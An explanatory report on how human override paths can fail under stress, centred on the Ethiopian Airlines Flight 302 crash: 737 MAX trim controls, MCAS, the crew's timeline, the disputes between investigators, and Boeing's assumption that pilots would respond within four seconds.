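# Override paths that fail under stress: cutout switches, manual reversion and driver overrides

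## What an override path is, and how the Boeing 737's trim controls provide one

An override path is a way for a person to stop an automatic system and take control of the machine. It can be a switch that cuts the system's power, a hand wheel that replaces its motor, or a pedal that cancels its braking. Aircraft and cars both depend on such paths. When engineers judge how dangerous a fault in the automation would be, they count on the pilot or driver to take over.

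The switch is only one part of the path, and it can work while the path fails. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX left Addis Ababa for Nairobi as Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. Just after take-off a sensor on its left side began to give false readings, and flight control software responded by pushing the nose down. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), at about 05:40:38 the crew most likely set the two switches that cut power to the motor the software was using. Five seconds later the software issued another nose-down command and the motor did not respond, as Boeing had intended. A little over a minute later, the first officer tried the hand wheel that does the same job as the motor. Within a few seconds he told the captain that it was not working. The aircraft crashed less than two minutes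 later, and all 157 people on board died.

After a fault starts, what has to happen before a person has the machine under control, and how long does it all take?

### Five steps and one condition

A person who overrides an automatic system has to get through five steps:

1. The person notices that something is wrong and that an automatic system is behind it.
2. They decide to take over, and choose a control to do it with.
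3. They operate that control.
4. The automatic system lets go: its motor stops, or its brakes release.
5. They bring the machine back to a safe state by hand and keep it there.

The path works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to operate + time to release + time to recover by hand < time available.

The left-hand side is the time required. Both times are measured from the start of the fault, which may be some time before anyone notices it. The time available ends at the last moment when recovery is still possible, which in an aircraft is well before impact. The margin can be small even for professionals. An email in the Senate Commerce Committee's *QRC Sim Testing* (2019) recalls a test in which a test pilot took 16 seconds to complete his response to a fault of the Flight 302 type, and describes the result as catastrophic.

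Adding up the steps is a simplification because they can overlap. A pilot can pull on the control column while still working out what has failed. The two sides of the inequality also affect each other. Each second of delay lets the system push the machine further from where it should be, which lengthens the recovery by hand, while holding the machine steady extends the time available. A designer who measures only how quickly a switch cuts the power is therefore testing only a small part of the path, and probably the easiest part.

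### Overpowering, disconnecting and turning off in advance

People override automatic systems in three ways, and each puts the burden on different steps.

The first way to override a system is to overpower it while it runs, by pressing a pedal, turning a steering wheel or pulling a control column against it. This is fast because most people do it anyway when a machine moves the wrong way, and they don't need to know what has failed. But the system keeps running, so the person has to keep applying force, and the system may act again as soon as they ease off.

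A cutout switch stops the automatic system from opposing the person by removing its power or disconnecting it from the thing it moves. Using one takes more thought, because the person has to work out which system is at fault and which switch disables it. The switch may also disable something useful along with the faulty function.

The remaining option is to turn the system off in advance. Before setting off, for example, a driver can disable automatic emergency braking, which brakes the car when it predicts a collision. The driver will then never have to notice and cancel false braking on a motorway, but the car will also not brake by itself when it should.

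The US regulation on automatic flight controls requires that pilots be able to make an "initial counteraction" of a failure without exceptional skill or strength, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). They may do so either by deactivating the system or by overriding it with the normal movement of the flight controls. This requirement covers the first moments of a failure, not how well the pilot can fly the aircraft afterwards in manual reversion, with the system off.

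Manual reversion means falling back on direct human effort after powered or automatic control has been lost or switched off. It matters most when the automatic system's effects persist after it stops. If a pilot cuts the power to a motor that has moved part of the tail, that part stays where the motor left it until someone moves it back. By contrast, when a driver cancels false braking, the brakes release and only some speed has been lost. Manual reversion therefore adds a physical demand to the fifth step, because the person needs enough strength and leverage to do the motor's job and enough time to do it by hand.

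### How a 737 pilot controls pitch

Two kinds of surface at the tail of a 737 control its pitch, the angle of the nose above or below the horizon. The stabilizer is the large horizontal surface, and all of it moves. A motor turns a long screw that raises or lowers its front edge. Raising that edge lifts the tail and lowers the nose. The stabilizer's position sets the pitch the aircraft holds without effort from the pilot, and pilots call adjusting it "trimming". The elevator is a smaller surface hinged behind the stabilizer, and pilots move it by pulling or pushing the control column. They normally use the elevator for immediate changes, then trim the stabilizer until they no longer need to hold the column.

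Boeing marks the stabilizer's position in units of trim, each about one degree, on a scale from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17. On Flight 302, the stabilizer was at 5.6 units at takeoff and at 2.3 when the crew cut power to its motor. Mis-trim is the difference between the stabilizer's actual position and the position at which the aircraft would fly hands-off at its current speed. The pilot has to make up for all of it with the elevator.

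The elevator can compensate for the stabilizer only up to a point. The angle of the stabilizer, the larger surface in front of the elevator, sets the tail's baseline lift, and the elevator adjusts the lift around that baseline. If the stabilizer moves far enough, even a full pull on the column cancels only part of its effect. Pilots may not be strong enough to pull that far. During the two and a half minutes after Flight 302's crew used the switches, they pulled with an average force of 94 pounds. Because hydraulic units move the elevator, most of that resistance came from a device called the elevator feel computer rather than directly from the air. The device sets the resistance according to airspeed and stabilizer position, to give pilots a sense of the loads involved.

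Boeing's safety assessment, as the company later described it to the NTSB, relied on pilots being able to return to level flight with the column alone or with stabilizer trim. Indonesian investigators found that the column was not enough by itself after studying Lion Air Flight 610, a 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018 after a similar sensor fault. In findings that AirInsight reprinted, they concluded that pilots could not counter the accumulated mis-trim with the elevator alone. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), an order from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires that Boeing's replacement software never move the stabilizer so far that the column alone cannot control pitch. The original software had no such limit across repeated activations.

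If the column is not enough, the pilot has to move the stabilizer itself. Pilots usually do this with main electric trim, using thumb switches on their control wheels to run the motor. The autopilot uses the same motor, and so do some automatic functions that work when the autopilot is off. Each pilot also has a trim wheel, connected to the stabilizer by a cable. The trim wheel spins whenever the motor runs. A pilot can grip the wheel to stop the stabilizer, or crank it with a fold-out handle to move the stabilizer by hand. One unit of trim takes about 15 turns, and each turn can take more effort in some flight conditions.

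The cutout switches sit side by side behind the flap lever. On the MAX, setting either one to CUTOUT removes power from the motor, which stops a faulty automatic command but also disables the pilots' thumb switches. Brakes then hold the stabilizer in place, and only the trim wheel can still move it. Setting the switch therefore completes the third and fourth of the five steps, and a pilot has to carry out the fifth by cranking the wheel by hand.

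### What MCAS did

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software on the 737 MAX. In manual flight with the flaps up, it moved the stabilizer nose-down when a sensor reported too high an angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the thumb switches. If the reported angle was still too high five seconds after they stopped trimming, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down again.

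The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau traced the five-second reset to an assumption that crews would use the thumb switches to bring the aircraft fully back to neutral trim. A crew that trimmed only part of the way back would still be out of trim when MCAS next activated. The first activation on Flight 302 lasted nine seconds and moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1. Reversing that by hand, at 15 turns of the trim wheel per unit, would take about 37 turns. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 units a second, so each further second of movement added about four turns.

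MCAS also removed a protection that 737 pilots could use without thinking about it. On every 737, pulling the column back interrupts nose-down trim commands, so a pilot who pulls back against a runaway motor will normally stop it. MCAS was meant to make the column heavier for a pilot who was pulling the aircraft towards a stall, and to do that it had to move the stabilizer nose-down during the pull. Boeing therefore suspended the interruption while MCAS was active, and its *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* confirms that pulling the column does not interrupt MCAS. The thumb switches still interrupted it, but the pilot had to recognise a trim problem to use them, whereas the older arrangement required only a pull.

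### The runaway-stabilizer checklist in March 2019

Boeing expected crews to treat a continuous unwanted MCAS movement as a runaway stabilizer, a fault in which the stabilizer moves without the pilots' command. There was an established checklist for that. On an aviation forum, 737fixer (2018), in *Has this been posted before?*, copied out one airline's MAX version, revised in July 2017. A contributor to the thread *B737 RUNAWAY STABILIZER NNC* (2019) posted the same sequence for the previous generation of 737 eleven days after the Ethiopian crash. With the final action from the version in Twin & Turbine (2019), a trade magazine, the order was:

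1. Hold the control column firmly.
2. Disengage the autopilot if it is on, and do not re-engage it. Control pitch by hand, with the column and main electric trim as needed.
3. Disengage the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, and do not re-engage it.
4. If the runaway stops once the autopilot is off, go no further.
5. If it continues, set both cutout switches to CUTOUT. If it continues even then, grasp the trim wheel and hold it.
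6. Trim the stabilizer by hand.

The second item, main electric trim, matters more than its place in the list suggests, because it is the quick way to undo a mis-trim and it stops working at the fifth item. After that, the crew has to correct any remaining mis-trim by turning the trim wheel by hand, so the aircraft is easier to fly if they trim the load off the column before cutting the power. Yet the instruction was easy to overlook, because it appeared as a sub-line under the autopilot item, with the words "as needed" and no statement of how far to trim. The NTSB left it out of a footnote summarising the procedure, and so did the trade press account in AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance*. In a version on Johan Percherin's *boeing 737 memory items runaway stabilizer*, a web page written after the crashes, main electric trim has its own line,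 with the stated purpose of reducing column forces.

The fourth item suited MCAS poorly because MCAS ran only when the autopilot was off, so disengaging the autopilot could not stop it. MCAS also stopped by itself after several seconds and paused whenever a pilot trimmed, so a crew could reasonably have been unsure whether the runaway "continues".

After the Lion Air crash, the regulator ordered airlines to add a shorter procedure to the MAX flight manual, and Ethiopian Airlines' records showed that it had done so for the aircraft that later crashed. The directive, FAA (2018), still had pilots use the column and main electric trim first, then the cutout switches, then the wheel. But it changed the test for using the switches, telling pilots to set them to CUTOUT if relaxing the column caused the trim to move. That test makes sense for an ordinary runaway, which stops when the pilot pulls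 on the column and resumes when the pilot relaxes it. MCAS, however, moved the stabilizer whether or not the pilot was pulling, and a pilot who relaxed the column during MCAS's five-second pause would have seen no movement.

The procedure worked on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same sensor fault. A different crew countered several nose-down movements with the thumb switches before the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off again. The NTSB recorded that the crew then flew on to their destination using manual trim.

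## How the override failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

The recordings from Flight 302 end about five minutes after liftoff. The table below starts at the sensor fault and gives UTC times from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau. The flight data recorder did not record cutout switch positions or MCAS activations, so investigators had to infer both. For example, if the flight control computer commanded trim and the stabilizer did not move, at least one switch must have been at CUTOUT.

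| Time | Event | Stabilizer (units) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 05:38:44 | Left angle-of-attack readings go wrong and the captain's stick shaker starts | 5.6 |
| 05:39:23 | Autopilot engages at the third attempt and trims nose-down | 5.6 to 4.6 |
| 05:39:45 | Captain orders the flaps up | |
| 05:39:56 | Autopilot disconnects by itself | 4.6 |
| 05:40:00 | MCAS activates for nine seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
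| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for about two seconds | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS activates again, for about seven seconds | 2.3 to about 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | Captain trims nose-up for nine seconds | about 0.4 to 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | Crew most likely set the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands nose-down trim and nothing moves | 2.3 |
| 05:41:20 | Overspeed warning starts and continues to the end | 2.3 |
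| 05:41:49 | First officer tries the trim wheel and soon reports that it is not working | 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | Power is back on; crew make two short nose-up inputs and try the autopilot | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS activates for about five seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | Recordings end | |

The figure of 0.4 is an estimate, from seven seconds of movement at the MCAS rate of 0.27 units a second.

### The 76 seconds before MCAS

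The crew were already dealing with a stall warning, conflicting instrument readings and a caution light when MCAS first moved the stabilizer. The left angle-of-attack reading had jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one never went above 15.3. The false reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and it kept shaking until near the end of the recording. His airspeed and altitude readings fell below the first officer's. Four seconds into the fault, a caution light for the anti-ice system came on because the sensor had also lost its heating.

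The pilots of Flight 302 got no message that the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing had meant every 737 MAX to display one, but the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which Ethiopian Airlines had not chosen. The message might not have helped much, since its checklist at the time listed no actions for pilots to take.

The captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt. The false data had raised the autopilot's minimum speed above the aircraft's speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate. When it disconnected, 32 seconds after being engaged, the aircraft was descending at about 1,400 feet a minute and the flaps were still retracting. Four seconds later the flaps were fully up and, because the autopilot was also off, MCAS could run.

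The same sensor fault left the engines at take-off thrust. The flight management computer was receiving two airspeeds that disagreed, so it stopped sending valid commands to the autothrottle, which would normally have changed to its climb setting. The thrust levers stayed where they were for most of the flight, with the engine fans at about 94% of their reference speed. The pilots got no alert, and the only sign was a small status display that still read "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1". They could have pulled the levers back by hand at any time without resistance from the autothrottle.

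### Thirty-eight seconds to the cutout switches

During the first MCAS activation the captain pulled back hard on the column, which only kept the aircraft roughly level. The Ethiopian bureau puts the force at around 90 pounds. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, put it at 100 to 125 pounds in comments published in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*. The captain then used the thumb switches for about two seconds, which recovered 0.2 of the 2.5 units that MCAS had just taken.

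In those seconds, a recorded voice was also warning "DON'T SINK", both main displays showed "PULL UP", and the captain was telling the first officer to ask air traffic control to let them stay on the runway heading. The first officer made three radio transmissions between 05:40:05 and 05:40:16. None of the warnings referred to the stabilizer, and the most direct sign of the trouble was the trim wheel turning beside each pilot's leg.

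At the second MCAS activation, the captain identified the trim as the problem. He asked the first officer to trim with him and held the thumb switches for nine seconds. That stopped MCAS about two seconds early and reversed everything it had done since 05:40:22. But the captain had never trimmed out the first activation, so the stabilizer returned only to 2.3 units.

Nine seconds of trimming with the switches had moved the stabilizer about 1.9 units, or roughly 0.2 units a second. At that rate, the captain would have needed about another 11 seconds to return it to 4.6 units, where it stood before MCAS first ran. He probably needed less than that, because the aircraft had been accelerating and a faster aircraft needs less nose-up trim. MCAS could not have interfered while he kept trimming.

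Instead, the trimming stopped and the crew switched off the motor. The first officer, who had 361 total flight hours, twice suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. According to the Ethiopian bureau, the captain's trimming ended at 05:40:37, after the ground-proximity warnings had cleared, and the switches were set to CUTOUT a second later. BEA says that the crew set the switches during the nine seconds of trimming. The recorder data cannot easily settle this, because the thumb switches are logged only while both cutout switches are in their normal position. The data would look much the same whether the captain released his thumb switch or the cutout switches interrupted his trimming.

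The difference matters to anyone designing an override. If the captain released the trim switch himself, he either misjudged how far he had to trim or thought the cutout switches would solve the problem. If the first officer cut off the electric trim while the captain was still using it, he carried out a correct checklist item a few seconds too early and took away a control that was working.

### Two and a half minutes with the motor off

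When the crew stopped MCAS with the cutout switches, the aircraft was 1,500 feet above the airfield, flying at 332 knots and climbing gently at 350 feet a minute.

The crew still had to hold the nose up by force. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did. Pitch swung between 7 degrees up and 2 degrees down, and the aircraft alternately climbed at up to 4,400 feet a minute and descended at up to 2,500. The pull averaged 94 pounds over the period. Even so, the aircraft gained about 4,700 feet before the crew restored power.

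The aircraft's increasing speed made the control column heavier and probably made the trim wheel harder to turn. About 40 seconds after cutout, the aircraft passed 340 knots, its maximum operating speed, and a loud clacking warning began. The first officer's airspeed reading then settled between 360 and 375 knots. Both pilots remarked on the speed, but neither reduced thrust.

The warnings contradicted each other about the aircraft's speed. The captain's stick shaker was still warning of an approaching stall, which usually means that the aircraft is too slow, while the overspeed warning indicated that it was too fast. The red and black stripes that mark dangerous speeds covered the captain's entire speed scale, because the false sensor data had raised the calculated minimum speed above the maximum. A pilot who trusted the stick shaker would have been reluctant to reduce thrust.

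At 05:41:46 the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not and offered to try it manually. The voice recorder picked up a click like the sound of the trim wheel's handle folding out, and about five seconds later the first officer said that manual trim was not working either. Moving the stabilizer from 2.3 units back to 4.6 would have taken about 35 turns of the wheel. Even if the wheel had turned easily, he would have moved the stabilizer only two-thirds of a unit in that time at two turns a second. So he had probably found the wheel too stiff to turn usefully, as later measurements of trim wheel forces suggest, but the transcript doesn't show whether it moved at all.

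The captain replied by asking the first officer to keep pulling on the control column. This was reasonable, since the nose dropped whenever one of them stopped, but it kept the first officer from turning the trim wheel with his full effort. Two pilots were not enough to hold the nose up and turn the wheel at the same time. Nobody mentions trim again in the published transcript.

The first officer was also handling the radio. He made ten transmissions between the first MCAS activation and the end of the flight, some only because the controller had asked him to repeat or clarify a request. At 05:42:44, with the aircraft still barely under control, the captain asked about the caution light that had come on just after take-off. The two pilots spent about ten seconds reading out that it concerned the heating of the left sensor. They had found the faulty component, but this did not help them hold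 the nose up.

### The decision to restore power

At 05:43:04 the captain said in a strained voice that pitch was "not enough". Four seconds later he said "Put them up", and the voice recorder picked up a click like that of the cutout switches returning to normal. Two short nose-up trim inputs then appeared in the flight data, which confirms that both switches were back on.

The evidence does not establish why the crew turned the trim motor back on. They may have wanted to use the thumb switches, since the trim wheel had not worked and pulling on the column was not enough. The two trim inputs fit that explanation, although both were very brief for a crew who had turned the motor on to trim. They may have wanted the autopilot instead, or both. The captain called for the autopilot two seconds after "Put them up". It did not engage, and could not have, because the 737's autopilot accepts no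 more than about 5 pounds of force on the column and the crew were pulling with something like 100.

The public evidence, including the published voice transcript, does not establish what the crew intended. The transcript has four time entries with no words beside them between 05:42:38 and 05:43:09, the last of them just after "Put them up". The NTSB calls the transcript incomplete, and BEA regrets the removal of passages that showed the first officer's difficulties.

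The crew then had about ten seconds before MCAS could act again. A continuous press on the thumb switches could have kept MCAS from starting and, at the rate of the captain's earlier nine-second input, recovered around 2 units of trim. Recovering that much would have required the motor to move the stabilizer as quickly at 367 knots as it had at about 330, and two short presses are too little evidence to show whether it would. The captain's next instructions were about the autopilot, climbing and turning back to the airport.

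MCAS then moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1.0. As it did so, the crew's pull fell from 100 pounds to 78 over three and a half seconds, perhaps from exhaustion, and the nose dropped from half a degree above the horizon to almost 8 degrees below it. They pulled harder again but could not recover. The Ethiopian report gives the peak force as 180 pounds in its history of the flight and 110 in its summary. When the recordings stopped, the nose was more than 40 degrees down and the airspeed had reached 500 knots.

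### What the three investigating bodies concluded

The Ethiopian bureau named a single probable cause, repeated uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS that put the aircraft in an "unrecoverable" dive, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). Ethiopia's transport minister gave the same account in Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737* (2022), saying that MCAS pitched the nose down until the pilot lost control.

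The American and French investigators accept that MCAS contributed to the crash but object to the Ethiopian report's treatment of the crew. The report left out the NTSB's comments, so the agency published them on its own website, which NTSB (2022) calls an "unusual step". In the central passage, reproduced in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the agency says that appropriate crew management under existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane". It argues that timely use of main electric trim and reduced thrust would have kept the aircraft controllable, even after the crew had used the cutout switches.

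BEA (2023) agrees with the Ethiopian conclusions about MCAS, and its criticism mainly concerns the period before MCAS ran. In its full comments, BEA says that once the stick shaker started, the crew should have held the column firmly, disengaged the autopilot and autothrottle, and lowered the nose smoothly. They did only the last of these. BEA also says, based on calculations and simulator work, that an airspeed disagreement message appeared five seconds after the stick shaker started. The checklist for that message would have required them to switch off the autothrottle and set thrust to 80%. Neither pilot mentioned the message on the recording, and BEA thinks they most probably never saw it.

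The investigators also disagree about how well the crew had been prepared. The NTSB calls the Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to all MAX operators four months before the crash. But Aviation Week reports that regulators only required airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions, not to provide formal training. Ethiopian Airlines distributed the instructions through an electronic document system. According to the BEA, this system gave the airline no way to check that crews had read and understood them.

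Investigators also disagree about why the sensor failed. The NTSB and BEA think a foreign object, most likely a bird, broke off its vane. The Ethiopian bureau found no bird remains near the runway and points to earlier electrical faults on the aircraft. The crew faced the same false readings in either case.

### Was the aircraft unrecoverable?

The aircraft was recoverable until about 05:40:37, because the captain's nine-second trim input had reversed an entire MCAS activation. It then gained thousands of feet while the trim motor was off. It can be called unrecoverable after 05:43:21, when the crew pulled harder than before and the nose kept falling. The recording does not show exactly when recovery became impossible.

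From 05:40:38 to 05:43:11, the aircraft kept flying only while both pilots pulled with great force, and they were not making steady progress. By the end, its climb had almost stopped and it was banking 21 degrees to the right. The crew might have kept it flying for longer if they had left the cutout switches alone, but it is much less clear that they could have turned, descended and landed under those conditions.

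The NTSB's claim about electric trim is strong for the period before cutout. The thumb switches worked when the captain used them, and he needed to hold them perhaps ten seconds longer. BEA adds that crews in Boeing's engineering simulator found it instinctive to use as much electric trim as they needed to relieve the force on the column. But those crews were in a session held to study this accident, so their reactions are weaker evidence about a crew who met the fault without warning. BEA also notes that they recognised such long inputs as uncommon in normal flight.

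The claim is harder to test for the period after cutout. Unless the crew turned the trim motor back on, the remedy was to reduce thrust and then use the column and the manual trim wheel. Both would have been easier to move at a lower speed. But the aircraft would have taken time to slow down, and reducing thrust tends to lower a 737's nose at first because the engines hang below the wings. The crew never tried reducing thrust, so the recording doesn't show how much it would have helped.

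BEA's criticism also fits the data. The captain kept trying to engage the autopilot while the stick shaker was active, and nobody worked through the conflicting airspeeds aloud. If the crew had set 80% thrust early, the aircraft would have been flying slower when the MCAS fault occurred. But following those procedures would not have prevented the fault, because both called for the autopilot to be off, and MCAS would then have run as soon as the crew raised the flaps.

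BEA also blames the crew's later omissions partly on the effort of pulling back, which it says probably reduced their awareness of the situation and their capacity to think. MCAS created the load on the column, which probably made it harder for the pilots to remember the thrust levers, so the crew's errors are hard to separate from the machine's fault.

### Two earlier steps that the switches depended on

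The Ethiopian and American positions are compatible if "recoverable" means recoverable under certain conditions. The override could work if the crew used the thumb switches to trim the load off the column before setting the cutout switches, and also kept the speed down. One pilot could then have held the aircraft while the other made small corrections with the trim wheel. The Lion Air crew who reached their destination had used the thumb switches first.

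Flight 302's crew used the cutout switches before completing either step. Cutting the power left the stabilizer at 2.3 units while take-off thrust kept increasing the aircraft's speed. The NTSB's finding that a way out existed is therefore compatible with the Ethiopian bureau's finding that MCAS had put the crew in a position from which the remaining controls did not get them out.

Neither step was easy to get right from the checklist, which left crews to judge how far to trim. Disengaging the autothrottle, as the checklist instructed, would not by itself have changed the thrust on this flight, because the autothrottle had already stopped moving the thrust levers. The crew had to pull them back themselves, but the checklist had no item for this. The instruction to set a lower thrust was in the airspeed checklist, which was for a message the crew apparently missed.

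The scale beside the trim wheel shows where the stabilizer is but not where it needs to be for the aircraft to fly hands-off at its current speed, so a pilot has to judge how far out of trim the aircraft still is from the pull on the column. On Flight 302, that pull was still about 80 pounds when the crew moved the switches to CUTOUT, and the switches worked just as they would have with no load on the column.

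## Estimating how long people take to notice a fault and respond

The crew of Flight 302 set the cutout switches about 38 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabilizer. Boeing had assumed that pilots would stop an unwanted MCAS movement in about four seconds, and it used that estimate to decide how much protection MCAS needed.

### How a human response enters a safety assessment

Manufacturers rate each fault they can foresee as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how rare the fault has to be and how much redundancy the design needs. The FAA calls a fault catastrophic if it would probably kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft, and advises that no single component failure should be able to cause one. Engineers can accept a major fault more often than a catastrophic one, because it might only reduce the pilots' control or add to their workload.

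Assessors rate the severity of a fault according to how they expect the crew to handle it. A stabilizer that keeps running nose-down can destroy a 737 if nobody reacts. If assessors accept that pilots will recognise the movement and stop it within a few seconds, they can rate the same fault as major, because it would then cause only a brief upset and some extra work.

Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as major. One reason was its finding that pilots could react in four seconds or less, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. That rating meant Boeing did not have to make MCAS compare two angle-of-attack sensors, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). MCAS used one sensor at a time, with the pilots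 as the backup. After the Lion Air crash, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the trained pilot was "part of the system".

How reliable would that backup have to be? By convention, a major fault on an airliner may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. Suppose a fault occurs at the first rate and kills everyone on board whenever the crew responds too late. Then

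accidents per flight hour = faults per flight hour × share of crews who respond too late.

To keep accidents below one per billion hours, no more than one crew in 10,000 could respond too late. This figure is only illustrative, because assessors had no accepted way to estimate the share of crews that would respond too late. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study looked for methods of calculating the probability of human error with a particular design and found none, according to the NTSB's 2019 report. An assessor who accepts that pilots will respond in time is, in practice, treating the share who respond too late as roughly zero.

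### Where the four seconds came from

Under FAA guidance for approving flight guidance systems, such as autopilots, manufacturers could assume that pilots would recognise a runaway stabilizer and complete the procedure within four seconds. Boeing applied this assumption to MCAS because it expected an unwanted activation to look and feel like a runaway stabilizer.

There is little evidence for the four-second figure. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that examined the MAX's certification, found no studies supporting the FAA's times for recognition and reaction, and noted that pilots in real accidents may take significantly longer. The panel discussed a reaction time of three seconds, which would leave one second for noticing the fault.

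On 1 November 2012 a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues about the company's simulator trials of a stabilizer runaway during a wind-up turn, which the pilot progressively tightens. One test pilot, helped by teamwork in the cockpit, recognised the runaway and reacted in about four seconds. The other, with less teamwork on the nose-up trim, took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and judged the result catastrophic. The engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the rating "with the assumption that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

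Six internal Boeing documents issued between 2015 and 2018 described four seconds as a typical pilot reaction time. They also recorded that a reaction of more than ten seconds was catastrophic, because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure takes the documents to be based on the 2012 trials. If so, the typical time came from one pilot and the slow time from the other. Boeing told the committee that it could find no record of sharing the documents with the FAA.

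The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its language about Boeing and the FAA is harsh, but this part relies on Boeing's own emails and test records. Even so, ten seconds is not a measured limit for the conditions of Flight 302. The test used a wind-up turn, which is more demanding than a normal climb, and Boeing rated the fault there as hazardous, one step above major, even with trained pilots working as a team. The trials also took place before Boeing gave MCAS more authority over the stabilizer in 2016.

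Michael Teal, the MAX's former chief project engineer, told the committee that he first heard of the slow result while preparing for his interview in 2020. He added that he had always known a runaway would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. The FAA's administrator similarly pointed out that pilots trained for a runaway. Neither answer addresses the trial's finding that a professional test pilot did intervene, but too late.

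### What Boeing left out of the test

To find out how pilots would handle unwanted MCAS activation, Boeing moved the simulator's stabilizer at the speed and for the length of time that MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column become heavier and watched the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to assess the response to the movement whatever its cause, so it did not simulate a failed sensor.

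On a real flight, the failed sensor also set off the stick shaker and messages that the two sides' airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. Neither Boeing's simulator tests nor the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed included those effects. In the simulator, the stabilizer was the only thing going wrong, so the pilots didn't have to choose between several possible problems, each with its own checklist, or decide which to deal with first. Pilots who come to a simulator to rate a stabilizer fault also have a fair idea of what will happen.

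In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS undoing his trim inputs, a group of Boeing engineers met to discuss the software and considered what a falsely high angle-of-attack reading would do. According to the meeting's notes, they concluded that a redesign was unnecessary because other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react and MCAS was small in comparison. But the warnings from those systems make it easier for a pilot to miss a moving trim wheel.

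Boeing also judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one, which would be true if the pilot fully corrected each movement before the next. But an engineer had written in an email that same month that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that two activations without any correction made the column too heavy to move.

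The records suggest that Boeing repeated only some of its safety assessments after expanding MCAS in 2016, though some accounts say it repeated none. Pilots assessed the hazard again in a simulator and left the rating unchanged, according to the NTSB. But Boeing did not repeat its separate analysis of single and multiple failures. That analysis had identified a false reading from one sensor as a possible failure, but Boeing had used engineering judgment instead of analysing it.

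Boeing also assumed, again based on FAA guidance, that pilots would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column, so the force would not last for "any significant duration". Flight 302's pilots had to keep pulling hard for two and a half minutes.

### The NTSB's recommendations and what the FAA did

The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that Boeing had not adequately accounted for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots' responses. It based this on the preliminary accident reports, and it pointed out that other manufacturers might have made the same assumptions under the same guidance. It made seven recommendations to the FAA:

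| Number | What the NTSB asked the FAA to do |
| --- | --- |
| A-19-10 | Make Boeing reconsider 737 MAX assessments that relied on immediate, correct pilot responses, taking every possible alert into account, and improve the design, procedures or training where needed |
| A-19-11 | Require the same for all other US-certified airliners |
| A-19-12 | Tell foreign regulators about A-19-11 |
| A-19-13 | Develop methods for checking assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures |
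| A-19-14 | Write those methods into regulations and guidance |
| A-19-15 | Develop standards for systems that help pilots see which failure matters most |
| A-19-16 | Require those systems on airliners |

The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes a review in which independent experts examined whether ordinary airline pilots could reasonably manage the ways the redesigned MCAS might fail. The experts found the design safe for a return to service and accepted a one-time simulator session for MAX pilots.

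The board also considered combining the checklists for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing airspeeds and disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors, but decided that pilots could complete the separate checklists after the improved training. It still wanted Boeing to give the airspeed message an appropriate priority, so that pilots would know what to do first during a busy take-off or landing. That item remained open in November 2020 because Boeing had not yet committed to a longer-term solution. The board did not make it a condition for returning the aircraft to service.

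In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the FAA to begin an expert review of the response times that manufacturers assume, including for failures that set off several conflicting alerts. The review also had to consider differences in pilots' skill and training around the world. A response time measured with a manufacturer's test pilots may not hold for a first officer with a few hundred flight hours.

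Progress on methods was slower. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by a human factors group at the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), reviewed the recommendations made after the two crashes and reported that no guidance yet explained how to validate a hazard assessment's assumptions about crews. It proposed that industry write a method covering response time, workload and errors, and that manufacturers test the crew's response to a fault both alone and in combination with other systems. The NTSB had asked the FAA to develop the methods with industry's input, so GAMA's proposal would give manufacturers a larger role in writing the standard for their own assumptions.

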